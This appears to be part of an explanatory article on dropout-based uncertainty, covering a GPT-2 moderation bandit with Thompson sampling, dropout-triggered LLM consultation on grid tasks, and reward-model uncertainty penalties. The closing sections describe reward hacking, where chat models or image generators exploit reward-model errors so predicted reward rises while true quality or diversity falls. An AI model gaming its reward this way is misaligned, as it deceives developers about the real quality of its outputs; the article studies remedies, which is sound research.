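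In one study, researchers replaced the last layer of GPT-2 with one that predicts the reward for each action, either publishing a comment or holding it back. A greedy agent always takes the action with the higher predicted reward, so it can stop learning too early. In the study's main dataset, about 36% of comments were toxic, and publishing everything would earn 0.46 per comment on average. An agent that had not yet learned to tell comments apart might therefore predict a higher reward for holding them back. It would then receive 0.5 every time and never collect the evidence it needs to improve.

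Thompson sampling avoids this by drawing one model from the posterior and acting as if that model were correct. With dropout, the procedure is:

1. Draw a new mask for the comment and run one pass.
2. Take the action with the higher predicted reward.
3. Record the reward, and update the weights after each batch of 32 comments.

One pass is enough because the agent needs only a single draw and doesn't have to estimate the spread. Suppose the predicted reward for publishing averages 0.4 across masks, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the prediction for holding back is always 0.5. If the predictions follow a bell curve, a random mask gives publishing the higher predicted reward about 16% of the time, so the agent sometimes publishes. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it would almost never publish. Averaging many passes before each decision would remove this variation and make the agent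 greedy again.

Felicioni and colleagues ran 20 simulations of 100 batches on each of four datasets and measured regret, the average reward lost compared with the best possible policy. Dropout had lower regret than the greedy agent on toxic comments and hateful tweets, and about the same regret on film reviews and offensive tweets. They write in their abstract that the greedy policy did worse than the Thompson sampling policies, but for dropout this was clearly true on only two of the four datasets.

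A Laplace approximation of the last layer, which gives that layer's weights a Gaussian posterior, had the lowest regret on all four datasets. It also did best on the hateful tweets with GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. But dropout needs less computation. A run took about 30 minutes with dropout or the greedy agent, and up to 45 minutes with the Laplace methods.

On the toxic comments, GPT-2's original dropout rate of 0.1 worked best of the rates tested. A rate of 0.05 led to less exploration and more variable results.

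Dropout takes little compute, but a simpler way to explore is to take a random action on a small fixed share of comments. The experiments don't include this method, so they don't show whether dropout directs exploration to the right comments or only adds useful noise. The objection by Osband and colleagues also applies, because the variation from a fixed dropout rate doesn't necessarily shrink as evidence accumulates. This may not matter much over 3,200 comments, but over millions, an agent that kept exploring at the same rate would keep losing reward.

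### Deciding when to ask for help

An agent can also use dropout to decide when to consult a language model. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to cross a grid without falling into holes. At each step, they ran it 100 times with a dropout rate of 0.2 to estimate its uncertainty. If the uncertainty exceeded a threshold, they asked an unmodified Qwen model to choose the move, giving it the network's choice as a suggestion.

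Asking a language model for help when the network's dropout uncertainty exceeded a threshold brought no consistent improvement on 8×8 grids, the size used in training. On 4×4 grids, the network alone earned an average reward of 0, compared with 0.95 when combined with a 32-billion-parameter language model. But uncertainty exceeded the threshold at every step on all the smaller grids, so asking the language model every time would have given the same result without any dropout passes.

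Their score was the entropy of the averaged prediction. They did not compare it with the entropy of one ordinary pass, the obvious alternative, which takes less compute.

### Reward models

Developers often train chat models against a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The chat model can learn to exploit errors in those predictions, so that the predicted reward rises while the real quality of its answers falls. One remedy is to lower the reward for answers on which several reward models disagree. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes this penalty as based on the variance of the reward models' scores, with a constant γ that sets its strength. The paper looks for a method that doesn't require training several models.

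Dropout seems an obvious way to estimate reward uncertainty, since one reward model could supply all the predictions. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists it as an option but cites Gal and Ghahramani's original paper, which predates the use of reward models to train chat models. Its own method uses ensembles or prompts. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) also describes earlier work as training ensembles, and instead proposes a single model that predicts a distribution of rewards.

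The clearest evidence about dropout comes from image generators, and it is negative. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that dropout rates above 0.95 in the reward model still led to reward collapse, in which the generator exploits the reward and its images lose their variety. The explanation is short. If training maximises the expected reward over random masks, the masks average out:

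average over images and masks of r(image, mask) = average over images of r̃(image)

Here r̃(image) is the mean reward over all masks. It is another fixed reward function, and the generator can exploit its errors just as it exploited those of the original.

This argument concerns the mean, so it doesn't rule out subtracting a penalty for variance. The penalised reward is also a fixed function, but it would be harder to exploit if the variance were high wherever the reward is wrong. Error detection depends on the same condition, but the condition is harder to meet here because training searches for answers with high predicted reward and low variance.
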